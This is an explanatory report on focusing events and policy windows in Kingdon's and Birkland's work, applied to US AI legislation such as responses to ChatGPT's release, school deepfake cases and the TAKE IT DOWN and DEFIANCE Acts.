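# Focusing events, policy windows and AI legislation

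## What are focusing events and policy windows?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. A policy window is a short period in which lawmakers are unusually likely to take up a proposal. Both ideas come from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* set out the multiple streams framework. According to this theory, policy changes when someone brings together a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics. Political scientists use it to explain why lawmakers act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious, and why some disasters lead to laws but many don't. In the United States since 2023, for example, sexual deepfakes and the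 deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots led to legislation, while other incidents involving artificial intelligence drew attention but produced no law.

### The three streams

Kingdon built the framework from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He conducted 247 between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes how Kingdon treated three acts as separate streams that can run in any order: a policymaker notices a problem, civil servants work out the options, and the policymaker picks the best. He rejected the view that they happen in that sequence. He drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Their model describes an organisation as a jumble in which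 some people have solutions and look for problems to attach them to, and some decision makers are looking for work.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers might come to treat as problems. They learn of these conditions through statistics (the unemployment rate, crime figures), feedback on existing programmes, and events. There are always far more conditions than anyone in government can attend to, and the attention a condition receives does not match any objective measure of its importance.

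In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts develop proposals. They float ideas over lunch, circulate papers, testify and draft bills, and they discard or revise whatever their colleagues find unworkable or unacceptable. Kingdon called this a "policy primeval soup". Attention can jump to a new subject in a day, but a proposal for major change takes much longer to mature, which is his main reason for keeping the two streams apart. If specialists waited for a subject to attract attention before starting work, that attention would be gone by the time they finished. Many proposals also began as answers to some other problem, or as ways to help a politician win an election.

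The politics stream covers party control of government, the demands of organised interests, and the national mood. Kingdon used "mood" to mean what elected officials think the public wants, which may differ from what it actually wants.

The separation between the streams is a simplification. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers already know that a solution exists. A problem without a proposal can therefore drop off the agenda before anyone has tried to solve it, which gives advocates another reason to prepare proposals early.

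### How a window opens and closes

A policy window opens in either the problem stream or the politics stream. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022) note in *Institutions in the politics of policy change* that problem windows follow events nobody can schedule, while political windows often follow scheduled events such as elections. An advocate can prepare two years ahead for a new Congress, but not for a particular tanker running aground.

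An open window leads to policy change only if someone joins the streams while it lasts. Kingdon called this coupling, and how it is done depends on the kind of window. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) restates Nikolaos Zahariadis's distinction between two types. In "consequential" coupling, a problem has already alarmed policymakers, and advocates try to show that their proposal addresses it. In "doctrinal" coupling, the proposal comes first, and its supporters push it when a new government or a change in the balance of power gives them a chance. Either way, even a finished bill for a recognised problem will not pass if the people who control the votes are unwilling to support it.

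In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs do the coupling. These are people or groups who invest time and resources in a proposal they favour, and they may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or outsiders. Kingdon, as quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, says they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, treats framing the problem as a central part of their work. Framing matters because people rarely agree at the outset on what went wrong in an event, and whoever defines the problem also influences which remedy is chosen.

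The USA Patriot Act is a clear example. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the American political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of the Act's provisions for years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed them without waiting to find out how the attacks had succeeded. The national commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year later and reported in 2004.

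How long a window must stay open depends on how many people can block a bill. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım observe that a single party with a parliamentary majority may need only a short window, while a presidential system may need a longer one because opponents have more chances to stop a bill. This makes it hard to pass laws quickly in the United States, though its federal structure partly compensates because a successful law in one state can open a window in another.

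Policy windows also close, usually before anyone has used them. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarizes Kingdon's reasons why this happens. People may believe the problem is fixed, whether or not it is, or decide that the effort is making no progress and stop spending time on it. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Advocates may also argue over alternatives without settling on one until the opportunity has passed.

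Hemesath and Wenzelburger dispute this account's assumption that action needs a worked-out proposal. In Kingdon's account, policymakers have too much information and too many options. But sometimes an event exposes a danger so unfamiliar that the policy stream contains no usable proposal, and governments act anyway. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest that policymakers then fall back on rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle (restrict first, and relax when the evidence comes in), and that national culture and the decision maker's own values shape which rule they use. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses, but it gives a useful reason to doubt that preparation decides everything.

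A more general reason for caution is that the framework is popular partly because its metaphors fit almost anything. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the core texts, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied or examined the framework. Critics complain that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. "Focusing event" is one of the terms used most inconsistently.

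### From Kingdon's three kinds of event to Birkland's one

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things. The first is a crisis or disaster, which he said can "bowl over" everything else on the agenda. The second is a symbol that suddenly catches on. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to represent how expensive machines were driving up the cost of medicine. The third is a policymaker's own experience, which can turn a legislator into an advocate or give a shrewd lobbyist something to appeal to.

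Kingdon did not think focusing events worked alone. A focusing event needs something to accompany it, usually a worry "already in the back of people's minds". It gains force when a similar event follows soon after, because people are then more likely to see a trend than a fluke. When Kingdon interviewed transport specialists over several years, every mention of air accidents came in 1979. An airliner had collided with a small plane over San Diego in late 1978, and a DC-10 had crashed in Chicago in 1979.

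Birkland thought the category too broad, because a symbol has no date or location and advocates manufacture symbols all the time. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, therefore kept only disasters. The book's definition, which has five conditions, has become standard among students of disaster policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, reproduces it in full.

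A focusing event must be sudden. Specialists may know that tankers run aground, but they do not know when or where it will happen, and nobody in the field can plan the event to their advantage, as campaigners plan a rally.

A focusing event must be relatively rare. Birkland later wrote that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent, so a large disaster can get less of a reaction from Congress than an earlier one of the same size.

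The event must be harmful or reveal "the possibility of future harms". So a near miss or a small accident can meet this condition if people see it as a warning of a larger accident.

The actual or possible harm must be concentrated in a definable place or in what Birkland calls a community of interest, a group of people connected by something other than geography. This concentration is why a plane crash moves politicians more than the same number of deaths scattered over the roads, even though flying is safer than driving.

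Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, so that those who would prefer to settle the matter quietly among themselves have no time to do so before the public finds out.

Commentators and scholars called COVID-19 a focusing event in scores of publications, but DeLeo and colleagues tested it against Birkland's definition and concluded that it did not qualify. Experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. Yet it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media. A very large crisis can therefore reach the agenda without meeting Birkland's conditions, through the buildup of case counts and other indicators. DeLeo and colleagues concede that the distinction is blurred. In the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the numbers rose so fast that they had much the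 same effect as a sudden shock.

### Why the events are only "potential"

An event can meet all five conditions and change nothing, which is why Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events. He describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers judge how much an event focused attention by looking back, so calling something a focusing event in the week it occurs is a prediction. Researchers typically count bills, congressional witnesses and news stories over about two years, although some effects fade sooner and others take much longer.

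According to DeLeo and colleagues, the odds that an event opens a policy window depend on the severity of the harm, how people frame it, and how government divides responsibility for the subject among agencies. Suddenness also helps, because if nobody could have foreseen the disaster, those responsible can deflect blame by attributing it to chance instead of negligence. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that the politics after an event varied considerably with the type of event and the make-up of the policy community, the specialists and groups who work on the subject. Research on floods that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that a single event tends not to open a window, and that experience accumulates over several events, including those in neighbouring jurisdictions.

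By 2019 Birkland doubted another part of his own theory. He had assumed that an event makes a problem clearer: investigators find out why it happened, the debate narrows to a few plausible causes, and lawmakers repair the policy that failed. He now called this account mechanistic and incomplete. Extra information can leave people just as divided about what it means, and in a field where disasters recur, a new one may add little information. Clarity might even hinder legislation, because compromise needs some vagueness, and defenders of the status quo who can see exactly what they would lose under a bill have every reason to resist it.

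Birkland argued that large events turn into symbols. Advocates could give Hurricane Katrina different meanings, even though no one disputed when and where it happened. This does not restore Kingdon's CAT scanner as a type of focusing event, because in Birkland's account the event comes first and the symbol grows out of it. The September 11 attacks also became a symbol, even in the narrow field of aviation security. The hijackers carried weapons past airport checkpoints and forced their way through cockpit doors that did not lock. If events focus attention on their causes, the debate should have been about checkpoints and cockpit doors. Congress dealt with both, but the attacks also revived many other ideas, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport staff, nearly all of which specialists had discussed for years. Birkland concluded that the attacks widened the debate, but he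 left open whether it settled on the most important issues.

### An oil spill, a reactor accident and school shootings

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that most Americans thought of as untouched. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. DeLeo and colleagues judge that the Act substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

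The case fits the framework closely. The subject had been before Congress for more than a decade, so a policy stream already existed, and the spill changed the balance between the two sides. Television carried pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals from Alaska in real time, and Birkland doubts that the same accident would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have spread such images so easily. The pictures changed the argument in congressional hearings. Environmental groups testified more often after the spill and named particular spills, while oil companies' representatives testified less often and talked about oil spills in general, because they had no account of the *Exxon Valdez* that would help them.

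In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its coolant and some of the fuel melted. The nuclear industry was in a better position afterwards than the oil companies would be ten years later. By all accounts nobody died, and there was no visible damage to photograph. The industry's representatives were also far readier to go before Congress, because they could argue that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked and that the accident was a success for safety engineering. Opponents of nuclear power, in a field that had already polarised, drew the opposite lesson. According to *After Disaster*, the accident's legislative results were less concrete than those of the oil spill.

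People can credit a dramatic event with causing a change that was already well under way. Many believe, for example, that the Three Mile Island accident destroyed the American nuclear industry. But Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting nuclear power had broken up by 1974, five years before the accident, and that new reactors were already "for all practical purposes, dead".

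School shootings are the hardest test because they meet Birkland's conditions about as well as any event could, but DeLeo and colleagues conclude that they do not often lead to policy change. The attacks at Columbine High School in 1999, Virginia Tech in 2007, Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 and Parkland, Florida, in 2018 were sudden and horrifying, and the whole country learned of them at once. They received heavy news coverage, and Congress spent time on them.

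Birkland and the political scientist Regina Lawrence studied how the news media and Congress explained these attacks. They found that reporters and members of Congress blamed much the same wide range of causes: easy access to guns, violent films and video games, lax parenting, communities that had failed their young people, and too little money for prevention programmes. The resulting federal legislation was far narrower, consisting of harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for security and prevention.

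Congress ended up there largely because those were the tools it had. The First Amendment limits what it can do about films and games, local authorities run the schools, and the National Rifle Association had enough influence in Congress to block effective gun control. DeLeo and colleagues argue that on a subject this bitter, groups flood the debate with their own version of the problem to crowd out their opponents. Attention grew, and it went into the fight over what the problem was. This is the main difficulty for anyone who expects a sufficiently shocking event to produce a law. Every one of these events was shocking, but there was no agreement on the cause and no majority for any strong remedy.

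### Why attention fades

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation for why such moments pass, which he called the issue-attention cycle. The public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem and quickly becomes concerned. Then people begin to see what a solution would cost and whom it would inconvenience, and they lose interest, often with the problem still unsolved.

Each side can use this pattern. Supporters of a new law have to act while people are still alarmed, and Birkland expects them to propose as many ideas as they can early on, before the range of options under discussion shrinks. Defenders of existing policy can win by delaying. After school shootings, the National Rifle Association and its allies said it was wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and warned against hasty decisions. Both arguments have some merit, but both also delay the debate until fewer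 people are paying attention.

In Downs's cycle, concern rises and falls, but Birkland holds that some events leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. The Oil Pollution Act and the aviation security rules adopted after 2001 both stayed in force after the public had moved on. Advocates can therefore use a few months of attention to pass a law that lasts after that attention fades. But passing a law after a disaster does not mean that anyone has learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many such laws only send more money to existing programmes, without close scrutiny of whether those programmes work.

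### Frontier AI and frontier-risk advocates

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier-risk advocates* are people and groups who seek rules to prevent catastrophic harm from these models, including the loss of human control over them. Seeking redress for people AI has already harmed is a different aim, although the same person may pursue both.

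## How can one tell whether an AI incident opened a policy window?

It is circular to identify focusing events by starting with a law and looking for the incident that came before it. If an incident counts as a focusing event only when a law follows, then focusing events always lead to laws, and no evidence could show that the theory is wrong. School shootings that no law followed would drop out of the sample. Birkland's term "potential focusing event" offers a way around this, because it lets a researcher classify an event by its own features first and then look at what legislators did.

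Kingdon's framework is especially open to this mistake. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024), in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, cite reviews that found 645 articles applying it between 2000 and 2022. The vast majority of such studies examine single cases, and critics have long complained that they offer narratives instead of testing hypotheses. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg reply that the framework now has a falsifiable central claim. The claim is that a subject is more likely to rise on the agenda if a window opens, the three streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur pushes for the change. Because this is a claim about likelihood, a single case can neither confirm nor refute it, and a fair test has to include incidents that didn't lead to legislation.

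### Five checks and four grades

Five questions, asked in the same order about every incident, make it harder to fit the explanation to the outcome.

1. Does the event fit Birkland's definition? The answer should come from the event alone (how sudden, rare, harmful and concentrated it was, and who learned of it when), before anyone looks at what legislators did.

2. Did hearings and bills on the subject rise within two years? Birkland's usual period suits American legislatures. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running count by a firm that tracks state bills, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a legislative session only every other year. A shorter period could end before their legislators had met.

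3. Did lawmakers cite the event? A citation shows that they used the event, which is weaker than showing that it changed their votes. Supporters of the Patriot Act could cite September 11 for powers they had wanted for years.

4. Did a law follow, and does it deal with the problem that the event exposed?

5. How far had the bill already advanced? If a bill had passed one chamber before the incident, it might have become law anyway. If it had sat in committee for years and then moved within weeks, the incident is a better explanation.

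A bill's introduction date can make an old proposal look like a response to a recent event, so its text has to be compared with earlier bills. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 21 did not let bills carry over. Bills that had not passed in those states by the end of 2025 died, and sponsors had to introduce them again.

The answers place each incident in one of four grades.

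| Grade | What happened within two years |
|---|---|
| No agenda effect | Hearings, bills and official statements on the subject did not rise above their earlier trend. |
| Agenda effect only | They rose, but neither the executive nor the legislature acted. |
| Executive action | A president, governor, agency or prosecutor acted under existing powers, for example by issuing an order or opening an investigation. |
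| Statute | A legislature passed a law, and the evidence ties that law to the incident. |

Attention and adoption should be assessed separately because they depend on different things. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a gap between noticing a problem and adopting a meaningful solution. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point to research that treats the final decision as a second round of coupling, in which political leaders win over opponents with concessions and package deals. An incident can therefore draw attention to a problem without leading to a majority for legislation, and calling that outcome simply a failure would hide the stage at which the effort failed.

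An incident can also get different grades in Congress and in a state legislature, so each level of government needs a separate grade. Grades for incidents after December 2024 could still rise, because the two years had not ended by December 2026.

### Measuring attention to disease outbreaks

The COVID-19 study by DeLeo and colleagues is a good model because it measured attention separately from whether the pandemic fitted the definition of a focusing event. They counted mentions of five diseases (COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu and Ebola) in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress, and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times*. They then compared the counts for each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020 with the number of human cases worldwide.

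Their method was negative binomial regression, which suits counts that swing widely from one period to the next. A standard model of this kind has the form

log(expected mentions) = *a* + *b*₁ × COVID-19 cases + *b*₂ × SARS cases + …

with a term for each outbreak. The outbreaks differed enormously in size, so DeLeo and colleagues measured cases in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series usually varies.

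In one analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases (about 1.7 million) was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the *Times*. About 685 extra SARS cases were associated with 16 percent more entries, and about eight extra avian influenza cases with 32 percent more, so Congress was evidently not responding to the number of victims alone. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 had a statistically significant effect on the *Times* but not on the *Record*. This is a reason to count hearings and bills rather than rely on headlines.

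The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that COVID-19 raised attention far more than earlier outbreaks. DeLeo and colleagues took the percentages directly from the coefficients, but the standard model uses a logarithmic scale, on which the COVID-19 coefficient for Congress (0.706) would mean that entries roughly doubled. They also had only nine months of data on the pandemic.

COVID-19 did not meet all of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, because it developed slowly, was global, and became known to officials before the public. American health agencies were taking emergency measures in the first week of January 2020, while widespread news coverage began in February and March.

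DeLeo and colleagues explain why it still moved Congress by sorting events by how fast the signs of harm accumulate and how long the event lasts. SARS was fast and short, like most disasters in the literature. Avian influenza was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was fast and long, and it opened several policy windows, one after another.

Congress enacted eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, and the first passed two days after it was introduced. These laws funded relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic. Two of them, including the $2 trillion CARES Act, have introduction dates in January 2019, before the virus had appeared, because Congress put the relief measures into unrelated bills that were already pending. A law's introduction date can therefore be misleading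 as evidence of whether an event prompted it.

Researchers cannot apply the whole method used for disease outbreaks to AI, because incidents as different as a faked photograph, a death and a stolen password have no common measure like a case count. They can still count hearings and bills before and after an incident, and read the legislative record to see why the numbers changed.

### How scholars have applied the framework to AI

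In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 US government documents on AI strategy, about 2,300 pages in total, from the government's AI website. All were published between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT. For each paragraph, he recorded, among other things, whether it mentioned a focusing event.

He sorted the events into two groups. "Traditional" events concerned technical advances, games, military rivalry, adoption by industry or government, and warnings from experts. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 percent of all events mentioned were traditional.

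The documents mentioned many events, but hardly any in which AI had hurt someone. Schiff found this surprising, since the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes. Officials did discuss the ethics of AI in 57 of the 63 documents, but in general terms, without pointing to particular victims.

Schiff's definition of a focusing event is deliberately broader than Birkland's. It includes technical advances, which would not normally meet Birkland's definition, so the study provides less evidence about disasters than the term "focusing event" suggests. Schiff also did all the coding himself, and most of the documents came from the executive branch. He acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. His results are good evidence that harmful incidents played little part in federal AI strategy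 before 2021, but they don't show how Congress or the states viewed the same incidents.

In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) treat the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. They argue that these companies influence all three streams, mainly in their own interest, and they add a fourth "technology stream" centred on the companies. Their later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), develops the idea that such firms combine roles that Kingdon's entrepreneurs usually hold separately.

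The people who gain from a policy window may not be the ones who want regulation. But a shift of power towards companies is a different outcome from more hearings or a new law, and an event could produce either without the other.

### ChatGPT's release as a test case

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to anyone, in November 2022 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. The release surprised most people, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. But OpenAI chose the date, and Birkland's definition excludes events that anyone in the field can schedule. The release also injured no one.

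Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal possible harm, and many people saw ChatGPT as such an event. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, describes how the generative models released in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about "existential threats" to humanity. But a threat to humanity does not meet another of Birkland's conditions, that the harm fall on a definable place or community.

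Kingdon's broader idea of a focusing event fits ChatGPT much better. Like the CAT scanner in his account of health policy, ChatGPT came to symbolize a larger issue. It also gave policymakers the kind of personal experience that Kingdon thought could influence them, since any senator could try it.

Congress took an interest within six months of ChatGPT's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16, 2023, under the CNN headline "Mr. ChatGPT goes to Washington" (cited in *AI policymaking as drama*). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with remarks generated by ChatGPT, so lawmakers almost certainly had the product in mind. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the "Oversight of AI" hearings, which continued into 2024.

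The number of state AI bills then rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to 635 in 2024, according to MultiState. These figures are only rough evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because they leave out the trend before its release and include bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. The 2025 total was larger still but falls outside the two-year period.

Governments also acted without new legislation. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Cheung finds that the United Kingdom changed its approach in response to the perceived crisis. *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines the first international initiatives on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the UK's AI Safety Summit.

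Statutes are harder to find. Congress had still not acted on comprehensive AI legislation when state sessions were closing in the summer of 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026). In May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, Colorado passed what National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) calls the first general state AI law. The state has since replaced it with a narrower one. The original law dealt with discrimination by automated systems that make important decisions about people, a bias that policymakers and technologists have known about for nearly a decade, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). ChatGPT may have helped the bill by making AI a popular subject, but the law addressed an older problem.

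ChatGPT's grade at the federal level is therefore executive action. It at least plausibly affected the agenda in the states, but Colorado's law is too weakly connected to ChatGPT to count as a statute under the fourth grade.

### How many laws would have passed anyway?

States now pass so many AI laws that one will follow almost any incident. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, then 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in 2025, when a new law was enacted about every two and a half days. An incident on January 1, 2024 would have been followed by 243 state AI laws within two years, even if it had influenced none of them.

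The timing of a law is weaker evidence of a policy window when similar laws pass often. Of the 144 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, an average of between five and six a month, so a deepfake scandal in 2025 was almost bound to come shortly before a deepfake law somewhere. Only two, in California and New York, were safety laws for frontier AI developers. When such a law follows an incident, coincidence is a less likely explanation, though the bill may already have been well advanced.

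Many of the laws also did very little. Twenty-seven contained no mandate, and some of those only set up or extended a task force. Another 22 applied only to government's own use of AI, and 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use it. Anyone who reports that a law followed an incident should therefore say which kind of law it was.

Other trackers get different totals because they define an AI law differently. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210, of which about 20 passed (roughly 9 percent), against 12 percent in MultiState's broader count. MultiState puts the average passage rate for state bills on all subjects at under 15 percent. To show that an incident helped, one would want the bills connected with it to pass at a clearly higher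 rate than other AI bills in the same tracker.

The legislative calendar can also make an incident seem more or less influential than it was. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws in 2025, 121 of them enacted by July 1. An incident in January will therefore soon be followed by far more laws than one in July, however serious each was. It makes more sense to compare the months after an incident with the same months of another year. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier.

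The number of AI bills shows no sign of falling. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a press release from a technology trade association, says that nearly every state with an active session introduced at least one.

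A single federal statute after an incident is much stronger evidence of a policy window than a single state law, because Congress rarely passes AI laws, although it debated 107 AI bills in 2024 by MultiState's count. The most convincing case would still be a bill that had stalled before the incident, moved soon after it, and had sponsors who named the incident as their reason.

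## How did deepfake scandals lead to legislation?

Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or videos of real people naked or in sexual acts. They led Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also gives websites and apps 48 hours to remove such an image once the victim asks.

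A second bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Senate has passed it twice by unanimous consent, but the House has never voted on it. Both bills deal with the same harm, and their sponsors cited similar victims, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the scandals from that of politics.

### The school cases of autumn 2023

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a high-school freshman in Aledo, Texas, learned that another student had used AI to put the faces of nine girls, including hers, onto nude pictures. Getting Snapchat to remove them took months, dozens of requests and a call from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan group of senators targets deepfake revenge porn with new legislation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Bill Targeting Deepfake Porn Unanimously Passes Senate* reports that the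 pictures were gone within an hour once Cruz stepped in.

That same autumn, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that classmates had made fake nude images of them too. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, was 14. In a statement published by The American Presidency Project, she said she had campaigned for deepfake laws after her school failed to act.

These cases meet only some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were sudden, and they harmed identifiable girls in particular towns. But the country did not learn of them all at once, and they soon stopped being rare. In June 2024 Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, told the Senate about many reports of deepfakes in middle and high schools. He described an Illinois school where at least 22 students had found out that March that they appeared in deepfakes (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S.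 3696*, 2024). The school cases therefore gained influence as they accumulated, as floods do, rather than through a single shock like the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on June 18, 2024. Berry, her mother and Mani's mother joined Cruz at the press conference, according to his office's *e-Newsletter*. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims*, mentioned "young girls targeted by their classmates" but no celebrities.

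The bill's 48-hour removal rule addressed the problem in Aledo, where the family could not get the pictures taken down. Cruz made this connection at the press conference, saying that nobody should need a member of Congress to intervene. This match between the problem and the remedy is better evidence of the case's influence than politicians' tributes to victims when a bill passes.

However, the Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal section covers both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal section mentions only the former. A court could therefore conclude that platforms have no duty to remove deepfakes, although the definitions also support the opposite reading.

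The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act originated before the school cases. Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office traces it to a bill she introduced in 2017 with Richard Burr and Kamala Harris. The Act also includes Klobuchar's SHIELD Act, a bill against distributing private intimate images without consent. According to Congress Docket's *SHIELD Act of 2023*, she introduced it in February 2023 and a Senate committee approved it that May, five months before the Aledo case. A federal law against publishing real intimate images might have passed without the school cases. Those cases better explain the removal rule and the explicit coverage of deepfakes.

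The school cases qualify for the grade of statute at the federal level because the law passed within two years, its sponsors named the victims, and its main new duty addressed the problem the victims had faced. The evidence that these cases won the votes is weaker, because the bill failed to reach the House floor in 2024 even though the same families were campaigning for it.

The states are harder to grade because many already had such laws. The Senate Commerce Committee counted 20 states with laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes by June 2024.

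### What the Taylor Swift images added

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. They came closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than any one school case did, since politicians and the public learned of them at the same time and the scale was unusual. Within days, on January 30, Durbin and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham introduced the DEFIANCE Act with two other senators, one from each party. Durbin and Graham's one-page summary of the bill, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), used the Swift images as its example of how people use deepfakes to harass women.

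The sponsors clearly used the event, but they had probably started on the bill before it. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) thanked the senators for working with the group on the draft, which would have been hard to do in less than a week. The sponsors also had a model in the federal right to sue over real intimate images, which Congress had given victims in 2022. The DEFIANCE Act offered a similar right to victims of fake ones.

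Swift was soon no longer part of the argument. When Durbin asked the Senate to pass the bill on June 12, 2024, he said that singers, actors and politicians were often targets, but he did not name her. He instead described at length the case at the Illinois school, where someone had digitally removed two girls' clothes from a photograph of them at their prom.

The schoolgirls could help a bill in ways that a news story about a celebrity could not. They and their parents appeared at press conferences, and victims testified at a hearing that Cruz held in Dallas. Berry was also from Cruz's own state. Their cases made the danger feel close to any parent with a teenage daughter, whereas a famous singer has lawyers and a large following. Paris Hilton, who later supported the bill, relied on the same contrast. She says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, and she asked people to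 imagine how powerless a young girl would feel if the law could not protect someone with Hilton's resources, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

The Swift images are graded as having an agenda effect only. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law within two years of their appearance, but almost nothing in its history connects it to Swift. Even the agenda effect is uncertain. The images gave the DEFIANCE Act's sponsors a good moment to introduce it, but they appeared three months after the school cases, when pressure for a law was already growing. To separate the effect of the images from that of the school cases, a researcher would need monthly counts of hearings and bills going back to before October 2023.

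A different kind of deepfake caused a scandal in the same month. On January 21, 2024, automated calls in an AI-cloned version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, responded 18 days later, on February 8, by ruling that a 1991 law's restrictions on artificial voices also applied to voices made with AI. The agency had been studying AI calls since the previous November, so the scandal probably sped up a decision it was already considering. That July, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass a bill on AI in elections (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770*, 2024), but the bill never became law. The grade at the federal level is executive action, which came quickly because the agency already had the power it used.

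### Why did one bill pass and the other stall?

The DEFIANCE Act was introduced almost five months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The dates below come from Congress Docket's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bill Sponsor and the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes*. The exception is the date the DEFIANCE Act first passed, which comes from a senator's remarks two days later in the Congressional Record (2024).

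| Step | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the Senate | June 18, 2024 | January 30, 2024 |
| First passed the Senate | December 3, 2024 | July 23, 2024 |
| House vote before that Congress ended | None | None |
| Reintroduced in the Senate | January 16, 2025 | May 21, 2025 |
| Passed the Senate again | February 13, 2025 | January 13, 2026 |
| House vote | April 28, 2025 | None by December 2, 2026 |
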